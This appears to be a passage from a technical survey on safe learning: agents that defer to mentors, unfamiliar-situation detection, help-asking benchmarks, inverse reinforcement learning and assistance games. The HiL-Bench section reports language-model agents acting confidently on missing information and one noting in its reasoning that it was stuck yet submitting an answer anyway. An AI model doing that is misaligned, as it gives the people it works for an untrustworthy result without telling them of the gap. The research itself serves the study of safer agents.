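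The agent also hands over control at random, for long stretches, to learn what its mentors can do. These handovers give it a known rate of learning, which Cohen and Hutter's agent lacks. Ignoring constants, it falls noticeably short of its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, or 10,000 of the first million. Here too, the agent and the mentor are compared from the situations the agent has reached.

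This method takes up much of the mentors' time. Under the schedule in the proof, a stretch of mentoring starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which is 1% at the millionth step. With a discount factor of 0.99, each stretch at that point lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At the billionth step, they are still in control about 26% of the time.

The agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that the safety rule will also stop the agent from achieving outcomes that require more skill than its mentors have. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe. The agent might also build a successor without the safety rule, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

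### If the true model is missing or underrated

All these guarantees assume that one of the agent's models is true. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as harmless for an agent that considers every computable world. It is a strong assumption for Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses, and the agent may get no warning when it is false. If every hypothesis on the list wrongly implies that the mentor might take some action, the agent will take that action without asking. It would discover the problem only by observing something that is impossible under every remaining hypothesis. Kosoy does not specify what the agent should do then, but a cautious designer would have it call the mentor.

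An agent can also fail because it gives the truth too little weight. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Kosoy helped to develop. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities where it has grounds for them and otherwise plans for the worst case.

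In the experiment, one arm of a slot machine paid 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the agent sometimes lost 1,000 when it pulled the better-paying arm. The reported losses imply that this happened on about 1% of pulls and that each run lasted 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The figures below are for Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

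| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophic loss | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

The badly mistaken Bayesian agent kept pulling the dangerous arm. Worst-case planning avoided this but lost a lot of reward in mostly safe worlds, where its regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent did consider risky worlds possible, so the experiment shows the effect of a bad prior rather than of leaving the true world out of the agent's hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent had an exact description of the danger to plan for. Neither had a mentor, and both cautious agents still suffered catastrophic losses in 4% of runs, because they had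 to pull the arms to learn which was which.

### What the mentor has to do

These methods require less of a mentor than human blocking does, because the mentor only has to avoid catastrophic actions, not recognise them in advance. A pilot who never attempts a certain complicated manoeuvre protects the agent from it, even if the pilot could not have predicted that it would cause a crash.

But people make mistakes, and Kosoy's test passes any action that the mentor has some chance of taking, whether by choice or by accident. A surgeon whose hand slips once in a million operations therefore does not count as sane, and an agent with an accurate hypothesis about that surgeon would be allowed to make the same cut deliberately whenever doing so seemed beneficial.

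A mentor may also have to take over in situations it would never have got into itself. Suppose an observer watches the choices of the agent that learned from a coin-tossing mentor, and let E be the moment when the observer becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. Cohen and Hutter prove that E is certain to happen when the agent is in charge, however pessimistic it is. Yet a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the choice that first causes E. Together, these results imply that the agent usually brings the observer close to 99% certainty, and the mentor's next toss then raises it to 99%.

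A suspicious observer harms nobody, but a surgeon who takes over halfway through an unfamiliar operation could be in the same position. The theorem limits who takes the final step towards a catastrophe, but not who made that step likely. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise say that researchers must study whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions.

### Computing the probabilities

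Even a finite list of models can be too long to use. If the agent is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, it has about a million hypotheses, and the factor N^1.5 in Kosoy's bounds is about a billion. Structure can help a great deal. Mentee's grid allowed 15^100 possible mentor policies, but Cohen and colleagues could treat each cell separately. They still had to approximate Mentee's planning and limit it to six steps.

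Agents that consider every computable world cannot do the calculation exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is not computable, and Cohen and Hutter say that theirs is tractable only with very simple models. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also tend to favour simple explanations, could replace the ideal calculation, but nobody has shown that the safety theorems would still hold. As with Bayesian imitation, the networks might all miss the same danger, and the agent would then not ask for help. Plaut and colleagues avoid the calculation by having the agent ask when its situation is too far from any in which it has already had help.

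## Asking a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent can also ask for help without assigning probabilities to models of the world, for instance by asking to see what an action would do. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets a learner request roll-outs, which are trial runs of a policy the learner specifies. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a roll-out of action 1 would show where it leads without the learner having to go there. Unlike a mentor's advice, roll-outs don't require knowing which action is good, but they do require a way to try actions without lasting harm, such as an accurate simulator.

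The algorithm requests roll-outs only when needed. In a large class of multichain MDPs, what Maillard and colleagues call its active regret grows as √T over T steps, and the number of roll-out steps grows as log T. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of 1,000 and about 14 roll-out steps.

The constants can be very large, however. According to Plaut and colleagues' 2024 paper, both bounds depend on a quantity γ*, which roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both grow in proportion to T. The guarantee is therefore weakest when irreversible actions can do the most harm. The method also assumes a finite number of states, and its regret bound is proportional to that number. A robot with a camera will almost never see exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply what it learned in one state to another.

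### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues rely on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Each situation is a list of n numbers, and the distance ‖s − s′‖ measures how much situations s and s′ differ. Let π^m(s) be the mentor's action in s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at this step if the agent takes action a in s. Then there is a constant L such that, for every pair of situations,

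|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

The left side compares two actions taken in situation s, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in s′. Suppose L is 0.1 and a surgeon has shown the robot where to cut in an operation at a distance of 0.02 from the present one. If the robot makes the same cut now, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 lower than if it did what the surgeon would do.

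Local generalization resembles the Lipschitz condition in SafeOpt, but it covers only actions that the mentor takes somewhere, so the danger of other actions can change abruptly. If the mentor always takes the safest action, a Lipschitz condition with constant L on every action implies local generalization. When s and s′ are a distance d apart, each action's safety differs between them by at most L × d, so the action that is safest in s′ is at most 2L × d less safe in s than the safest action in s.

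Whether the assumption holds depends on the numbers used to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded size as a single number might violate the assumption. A better description would give the two spots very different numbers.

### Why asking rarely can fail

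Local generalization is not enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in the worst case, any agent whose queries grow sublinearly is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if its mentor never would.

In the proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. This range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss determines the right action in each. The right action carries no risk. The wrong action's risk rises from zero at the edges of a section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

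With more sections, the agent leaves more of them unqueried, but each mistake is less dangerous. If there were as many sections as steps, an agent that chose wrongly every time would survive a long run with probability at least e^(−L/2), or about 61% if L is 1. The proof therefore uses an intermediate number of sections, the geometric mean of the number of queries and the number of steps.

Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It never asks in at least 30,600 of the roughly 31,600 sections. It can only guess there, so it makes about 484,000 mistakes, each with an average risk of 0.0008%. Its chance of survival is about 2%. If it asks 10,000 times in 100 million steps, its chance of survival falls to about four in a million. Knowing L and every situation in advance would not help the agent.

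### Limits on the mentor's policy

The proof relies on mentor policies that switch between actions more and more often as the run gets longer. A designer can rule out such policies by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of limited complexity. Learning theory has two standard measures of this complexity, which are simplest to describe for two actions.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Suppose a surgeon operates only on tumours above a certain size, but the robot doesn't know the cutoff. For a single tumour, either decision is possible. For two tumours of different sizes, no policy in the set operates on the smaller and leaves the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. In the proof above, a policy can take either action in each section, so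 the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing the situations one at a time. It is infinite in the tumour example because the opponent can keep presenting a tumour from the middle of the range where the surgeon's decision is still uncertain, and each mistake only halves that range.

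Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if the VC dimension is finite and no group of situations is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. This second condition limits how precisely an opponent can choose the situations. If σ is 0.1, and certain tumour sizes make up 1% of the reference distribution, each new tumour has at most a 10% chance of being one of those sizes. The assumption is reasonable for patients because nobody selects their tumours to make the robot fail.

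The agent needs both a limit on complexity, which restricts how many mistakes it makes, and local generalization, which restricts the harm each one does. Without local generalization, any departure from the mentor could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even when the VC dimension is finite and no opponent can choose exactly which situations the agent faces.

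### Proposing an action and checking the distance

The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. At each step it does the following:

1. It proposes an action by a random draw in which candidates with more weight count for more.
2. It searches its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that case is farther away than a threshold ε, or if there is no such case, it asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new case.
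4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. With a small fixed probability at every step, it also queries the mentor at random. It then cuts the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor to about 37% of what it was, relative to the others.

The robot has to search only the cases in which the surgeon took the action the robot is proposing. Suppose the robot proposes to cut, but in the most similar case the surgeon stopped. That case doesn't show that cutting is safe, so the robot looks for the nearest case in which the surgeon cut. If that case is within ε, local generalization limits the extra risk of cutting to L × ε.

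The distance check limits the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Near the point where the surgeon switches from cutting to stopping, the robot may have similar stored cases of both, so either proposal would pass the check. The random queries gradually correct such errors by reducing the weight of policies that switch in the wrong place. Without these queries, the robot could keep taking the same small risk until it caused a catastrophe.

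The agent does not need to know L. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes a reward or a probability of catastrophe.

### Three reductions

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another. A designer could therefore start from a different learning algorithm and reuse the rest of the proof.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional queries.** The proof starts with an ordinary learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. If it sees the answer at only k of T steps on average, chosen at random, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the limit for k steps with constant feedback.
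2. **From few mistakes to little danger.** Adding the distance check limits the cost of each mistake to L × ε. The total added risk is therefore at most L × ε times the expected number of mistakes.
3. **From little danger to high reward.** The algorithm stays the same. Its regret in an MDP is at most T + 1 times the limit on the total added risk.

An agent can avoid catastrophe without being useful, as a surgical robot does if it never operates. The last reduction still works because the agent never sees the payoffs μ, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. One such function could be the probability that an action leads to a chosen group of states, such as those in which the tumour is gone. The guarantee then implies that the agent reaches these states almost as often as the mentor does.

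To bound the regret, Plaut and colleagues add and subtract the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. This splits the regret into two parts:

- State-based regret = reward of the mentor's actions in the mentor's states − reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states
- Action-based regret = reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states − reward of the agent's actions in the agent's states

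Suppose the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell. Every action in Hell earns no reward, so the agent has no action-based regret there, and the whole loss of T − 1 is state-based.

If R is the limit on the total added risk and T is the length of the run, state-based regret is at most T × R, because one wrong action can leave the agent in worse states for the rest of the run. This bound is sublinear in T only because R goes to zero as T grows. If R stayed at 1%, the bound would grow in proportion to T. Action-based regret is at most R if rewards also satisfy local generalization. Otherwise, it is at most the expected number of mistakes.

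### How many queries it takes

For situations described by n numbers, the bounds on queries and on regret both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The 2024 algorithm is similar, but its bound on queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out the same factors, the bounds are:

| Dimensions (n) | Queries, 2025 | Queries, 2024 | Added risk, 2025 | Added risk, 2024 |
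|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 251,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The 2025 algorithm's bound on queries is lower than the other algorithm's, but its bound on added risk is somewhat higher. With ten dimensions, both algorithms would ask the mentor on more than half of all steps, and neither would give a useful safety guarantee.

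In one dimension, most of the 2025 algorithm's queries are random. Its threshold ε is 0.001, so about 1,000 stored cases are enough to cover a range of length 1. In ten dimensions, the threshold is much looser, at 0.28, but covering the space still takes about 285,000 cases. Doubling the width of the space in every dimension multiplies this number by 2^10, or 1,024.

The agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly. By the same formula, a run would have to last 100 million steps for the agent to ask on only 1% of them with one dimension, a trillion steps with two, and 10^44 with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear in many dimensions. They suggest giving the agent a set of records at the start, so the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space.

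### What the guarantee takes for granted

The agent must measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, which are unlike any the agent has learned from. The agent doesn't need to know how the numbers describe a situation as long as something gives it the correct distance to the nearest stored case. But the distance can't reflect anything the sensors don't detect. If a robot can't feel that a patient's blood vessels are fragile, it may measure zero distance between that patient and one with healthy vessels, and so not ask the mentor.

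The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. A designer could make this set broad, but then computation becomes a problem. For a finite VC dimension d, the 2024 algorithm replaces the set with a finite list of up to (41/ε)^d candidates. In one dimension with a million steps, ε is 0.0001. With a VC dimension of 10, the list could contain up to about 10^56 policies, far too many to update one by one. Plaut and colleagues say their 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use either.

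Finally, the guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor, who must also be available whenever the agent asks. The 2024 paper suggests that if nobody can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one has no guarantee of eventually outperforming a mediocre mentor.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

In practice, designers often use a neural network that they trained for another purpose, such as labelling photographs, to judge whether an input is familiar. The network produces an internal description of each input, called its features, and some detectors measure how far these lie from the features of the training data. Others measure the network's confidence in its answer.

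Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether a feature-based detector could flag dogs as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so it gave them similar features.

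A network's confidence can be a misleading sign of whether an input is familiar. The network may have low confidence when classifying a blurred photograph of a cat, even though its training data included cats, and high confidence that an aeroplane is a dog if its training data included no aeroplanes.

Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs could not fully separate the two by their features. Keeping only the most useful features improved a standard distance-based detector by more than ten percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and features that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at finding others. Using larger networks or combining several networks did not solve the underlying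 problem.

This is a serious difficulty for Plaut and colleagues' method, but an agent asking for help needs to know whether the mentor's earlier action is still a good one, which doesn't require detecting everything new. A delivery robot that has learned to stop for cats can safely mistake a dog for a cat. A mistake is dangerous when the network ignores a difference that would change the mentor's action.

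A designer can't choose a detector by its published score alone. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best image detector depends on which kind of images count as familiar. It also reports that one supposedly unfamiliar photograph in a traditional benchmark was a duplicate of one in the familiar collection.

The same problem appears when agents act over time. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were fairly easy to detect. The best detector for a stuck control was one that estimates how common a state is. Another did best when the lander's dynamics changed, but with a trade-off involving detection delay. Delay matters a great deal when mistakes are irreversible, because an alarm after a crash comes too late to prevent it.

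### Agents that learn when to ask

Another option is to test different rules for asking and choose one that works well. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compares 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. A novice agent that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar versions of them. At each step, it could act or take a penalty and hand control to an expert. The novice had never worked with the expert before the test.

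No method came first in more than three environments. Handing over at random, with a probability chosen in advance, was often competitive. Methods based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a measure of confidence can show that an agent needs help even if it is a poor measure of familiarity.

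Part of the difficulty was choosing a rule without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues solved this by rehearsing on the novice's training tasks, where the novice played the expert and a deliberately weakened copy of it played the novice. Methods that used this rehearsal did best in 14 environments. Replacing it with a perfect forecast of test performance rarely helped much. More flexible rules trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better in 10 environments, so the main limitation was the simple confidence and familiarity rules.

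The flexible rules usually worked better when their input included the raw situation as well as the novice's internal state. Evidently, an agent trained only to do a task does not learn to represent its own limits in an easily usable form.

These scores measure average reward minus a penalty for using help, so they are a poor measure of protection from catastrophe. An agent that hands control to the mentor at random on 10% of steps will face 90% of the dangerous steps alone. The experiments also reset the environment after each attempt.

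Agents based on language models can ask questions in words, but they often fail to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent could ask for any missing piece, and another language model, standing in for a person, answered relevant questions. The table gives the share of tasks that leading models of early 2026 solved in at least one of three attempts.

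| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The drop is steep partly because an agent has to find every gap to solve a task. On the database tasks, Claude found 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts.

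The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and confidently acted on wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed but did not act on it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Detecting the unfamiliar situation would not have been enough in those cases, because the agent also needed a rule that made it stop and ask.

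Most gaps became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude found only 11% of the gaps when it had to ask its questions without inspecting the database. The robot must still be able to stop safely when it discovers a gap partway through a task.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule under which a weaker model keeps estimating its own chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The bound on the rule's regret depends on how well calibrated these estimates are. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. The rule worked as predicted in simulation, but the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are calibrated well enough.

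Models can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, giving it a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward at the end of a task for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something more general than which database details tend to be missing.

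The right balance between useful and unnecessary questions depends on how much harm a missed question could do. Trinh and colleagues' main score gives equal weight to finding the gaps and avoiding irrelevant questions. That makes sense for a programmer who can correct the code later. If a missed question could lead to a severed nerve, a designer should accept many unnecessary questions. The training also relies on gaps that people planted, so that a program can check which questions were useful. In a test copy of a database, a model can safely learn from questions it failed to ask, but in real use it will have to recognise gaps that nobody has marked.

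## Inferring what people value from what they do

A mentor's answer covers one situation and, if local generalization holds, similar ones. In a situation unlike any of these, an agent that knew what the mentor was trying to achieve could still act sensibly, while one that had only cloned the mentor's behaviour would have nothing to copy. Knowing the goal can also let an agent outperform the mentor. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation cannot do this.

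### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the definition to Ng and Russell (2000) and summarise the methods that followed. The first ones assumed that people act optimally. Later ones assume a noisily rational person, who usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't:

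P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q_R(s, a)) / Σ over actions a′ of exp(β × Q_R(s, a′))

Here Q_R(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, if R is their reward function. The number β measures how reliably they choose well. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always take the best action. A Bayesian agent can use this formula to update its probability for each possible reward function after every choice it observes.

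Suppose a surgeon can reach a tumour by a short route, which passes close to the facial nerve and a large vein, or by a long route that avoids both. The robot considers three equally likely reward functions, in which the surgeon cares most about finishing quickly, protecting the nerve, or limiting bleeding. The short route is better by 2 points under the first, and the long route is better by 2 points under the other two. With a β of 1, a noisily rational surgeon takes the better route 88% of the time. The robot sees the surgeon take the long route once.

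| What the surgeon cares about | Probability before | Chance of taking the long route | Probability after | Reward for cutting the nerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing quickly | 33% | 12% | 6% | 1 |
| Protecting the nerve | 33% | 88% | 47% | −100 |
| Limiting bleeding | 33% | 88% | 47% | 1 |

The last column is for a later patient, whose tumour has grown around the nerve. Peeling the tumour away has a reward of 0. Cutting through the nerve would be quicker and cause less bleeding than peeling. No surgeon in the robot's records has faced this choice.

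If the surgeon takes the long route in ten operations, the probability of the first reward function falls to about one in a billion. The other two stay at 50% each, because they predict the same choices, so the robot never learns from these operations whether it may cut the nerve. Some early methods keep only one reward function that fits the data, so they would need another rule to break this tie and might choose the one that favours cutting.

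A robot that averages over all three reward functions after the first operation gives cutting an expected reward of about −46, so it peels the tumour away instead. This works only because someone included protecting the nerve among the reward functions; without it, the robot would be certain that cutting was better.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The robot could resolve this ambiguity by watching an operation where the nerve and the vein lie on different sides. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a deeper ambiguity that arises because people make mistakes, and that no amount of watching can remove.

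They imagine an agent that already knows what a person would do in every situation. The agent has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including the person's biases. Any reward function will fit, because there is always some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. For a surgeon who always protects the nerve, the possible explanations include:

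- The surgeon wants to protect the nerve and plans well.
- The surgeon wants to sever the nerve but always takes the worst action for that purpose.
- The surgeon wants nothing and acts purely from habit.
- The surgeon values each movement for its own sake.

All four explanations make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over another. But a robot that accepted the second and tried to help would sever the nerve.

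Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, which here means the one with the shortest computer program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method fails to identify what people value. A program that explains everything a person does by habit is only a few instructions longer than one that just describes the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description. The explanation that the surgeon wants to sever the nerve and plans as badly as possible is also about as short as the sensible one, because the two programs differ by little more than two minus signs, one reversing the goal and the other reversing the planning.

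The sensible explanation is probably longer than the explanation from habit, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it applies. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions. The sensible explanation therefore needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain. If it is 100 bits longer than the explanation from habit, a preference for simplicity makes it about 10^30 times less likely.

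Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs about the simple explanations apply to computer languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and they support this with informal arguments. Even if the conjecture is false, the agent still has to deal with the opposite reward function. The explanation with that function may not be exactly as long as the sensible one, and each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, but the theorem doesn't establish which is shorter.

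### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree on what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake.

Noisy rationality is one such assumption. It rules out the surgeon who wants to sever the nerve and always fails, but a robot that relies on it will misread systematic mistakes. Suppose a surgeon habitually forgets a safety check. One reward function scores making the check 2 points above skipping it, and another scores it 2 points below. Each time the surgeon forgets, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After five operations, a robot that started with even odds puts them at about 22,000 to 1 that the surgeon prefers to skip the check.

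An agent can try to learn a person's biases along with their rewards. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) takes this approach. It cites Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that biases can make behaviour more informative about a person's rewards, but that an agent with the wrong model of the biases can infer the rewards badly.

People may also still be learning what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person learning which arms of a slot machine pay, with help from a robot that sees the person's choices but not the payouts. They find that people who play better alone are not always easier to help, because a less successful way of playing can reveal more about the payouts.

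Another option is to trust what people say they want. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, readers discuss an agent that treats anything a person does as a possible mistake, except what they say about how they want their life to go. One reader objects that they are almost certainly mistaken about that too.

Asking people questions can distinguish between reward functions that fit their past choices equally well. A surgeon could say whether the nerve or the vein was the reason for the long route. But speech is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. A surgeon who wanted to sever the nerve and always lied about it would give the same answer as one who wanted to protect it. Combining several kinds of evidence helps because each relies on a different assumption. For example, if a surgeon habitually forgets a check, asking about it may reveal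 that the omission was a mistake.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Calling makes sense for either goal, though the two are opposites. An observer who could read the steps of her reasoning, and knew what each step meant, could tell which goal she had.

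If we assume only that people act for their goals more often than against them, we can infer that the surgeon who always protects the nerve cares about it. That assumption is too weak to distinguish a habit from a value, as in the case of the forgotten check. In such cases, a designer needs a better model of people or a person to ask.

### Assistance games

A robot that infers what people want should help them get it, not start wanting it for itself. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should get it for them. In the paper's framework, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the robot a reason to learn the function and the person a reason to teach it, because learning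 and teaching both raise the reward they share.

A person can sometimes teach a robot more by doing a task differently from how they would do it alone. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which the person first makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose that θ is 0.52 and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If they did the same with the robot watching, it would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If they instead made one of each, their items would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot would learn that paperclips and staples have similar value and make 50 of each, worth 50. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes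 that people act as if no robot were there, so it does not account for this kind of teaching.

The robot can also ask questions, and does so when the answer is worth more than the penalty for asking. In the operation on the tumour around the nerve, peeling is worth 0 and cutting is worth 1 if the surgeon would permit it. There is a 53% chance that the surgeon would, so asking first is worth 0.53 minus the penalty.

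Now suppose the robot is 99.5% sure that the surgeon does not mind losing the nerve. Cutting immediately has an expected reward of 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, and asking first would raise this by 0.5. If interrupting the surgeon lowers the reward by more than 0.5, the robot cuts without asking and accepts a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe. An assistance game therefore does not rule out catastrophes. Its protection depends on the robot's estimates of how likely and how bad the harm would be.

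Uncertainty about the goal does not always leave the person in control. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The person places the first of the two remaining blocks, and the robot places the second. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

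The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A person acting as though alone would always do this if they wanted A, and half the time if they wanted B, so the move raises the robot's probability for A from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.25, the new probability is 0.4. A is still less likely than B, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and also completed B. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot prevent the robot from completing B.

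The remedy is for the robot to treat each move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could make that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works for perfectly rational people in tasks where they can send such signals without doing worse at the task. But if someone who wanted B didn't know the convention and put the first block at the side, they would get A.

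Inference is even harder when a robot serves several parties, such as a patient, a surgeon and a hospital. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) apply impossibility theorems from voting theory to this case and suggest that people with different goals may mislead the robot about what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has the agent increase people's influence over what happens next instead of inferring their rewards, because even slightly wrong rewards can lead to catastrophic outcomes.

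### Written rewards and unseen lava

A designer can also write the reward function down, but will probably think only of familiar situations. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. After deployment, the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

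Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following the written one would earn on the test maps)

The test maps contain no lava, so a true reward function that penalises lava heavily and one that ignores it lead to the same prediction. The robot can learn from Alice's function how much she dislikes grass, but it remains as uncertain about lava as before.

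A robot that is uncertain about the value of lava may still drive into it. Suppose the lava could be worth −10, 0 or 10 points, with equal probability, and crossing it saves 2 points. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward function, much as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst plausible world. Crossing is then worth −8, so the robot goes around.

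In simulations where lava covered 5% of each new map, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground. The task was much harder when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

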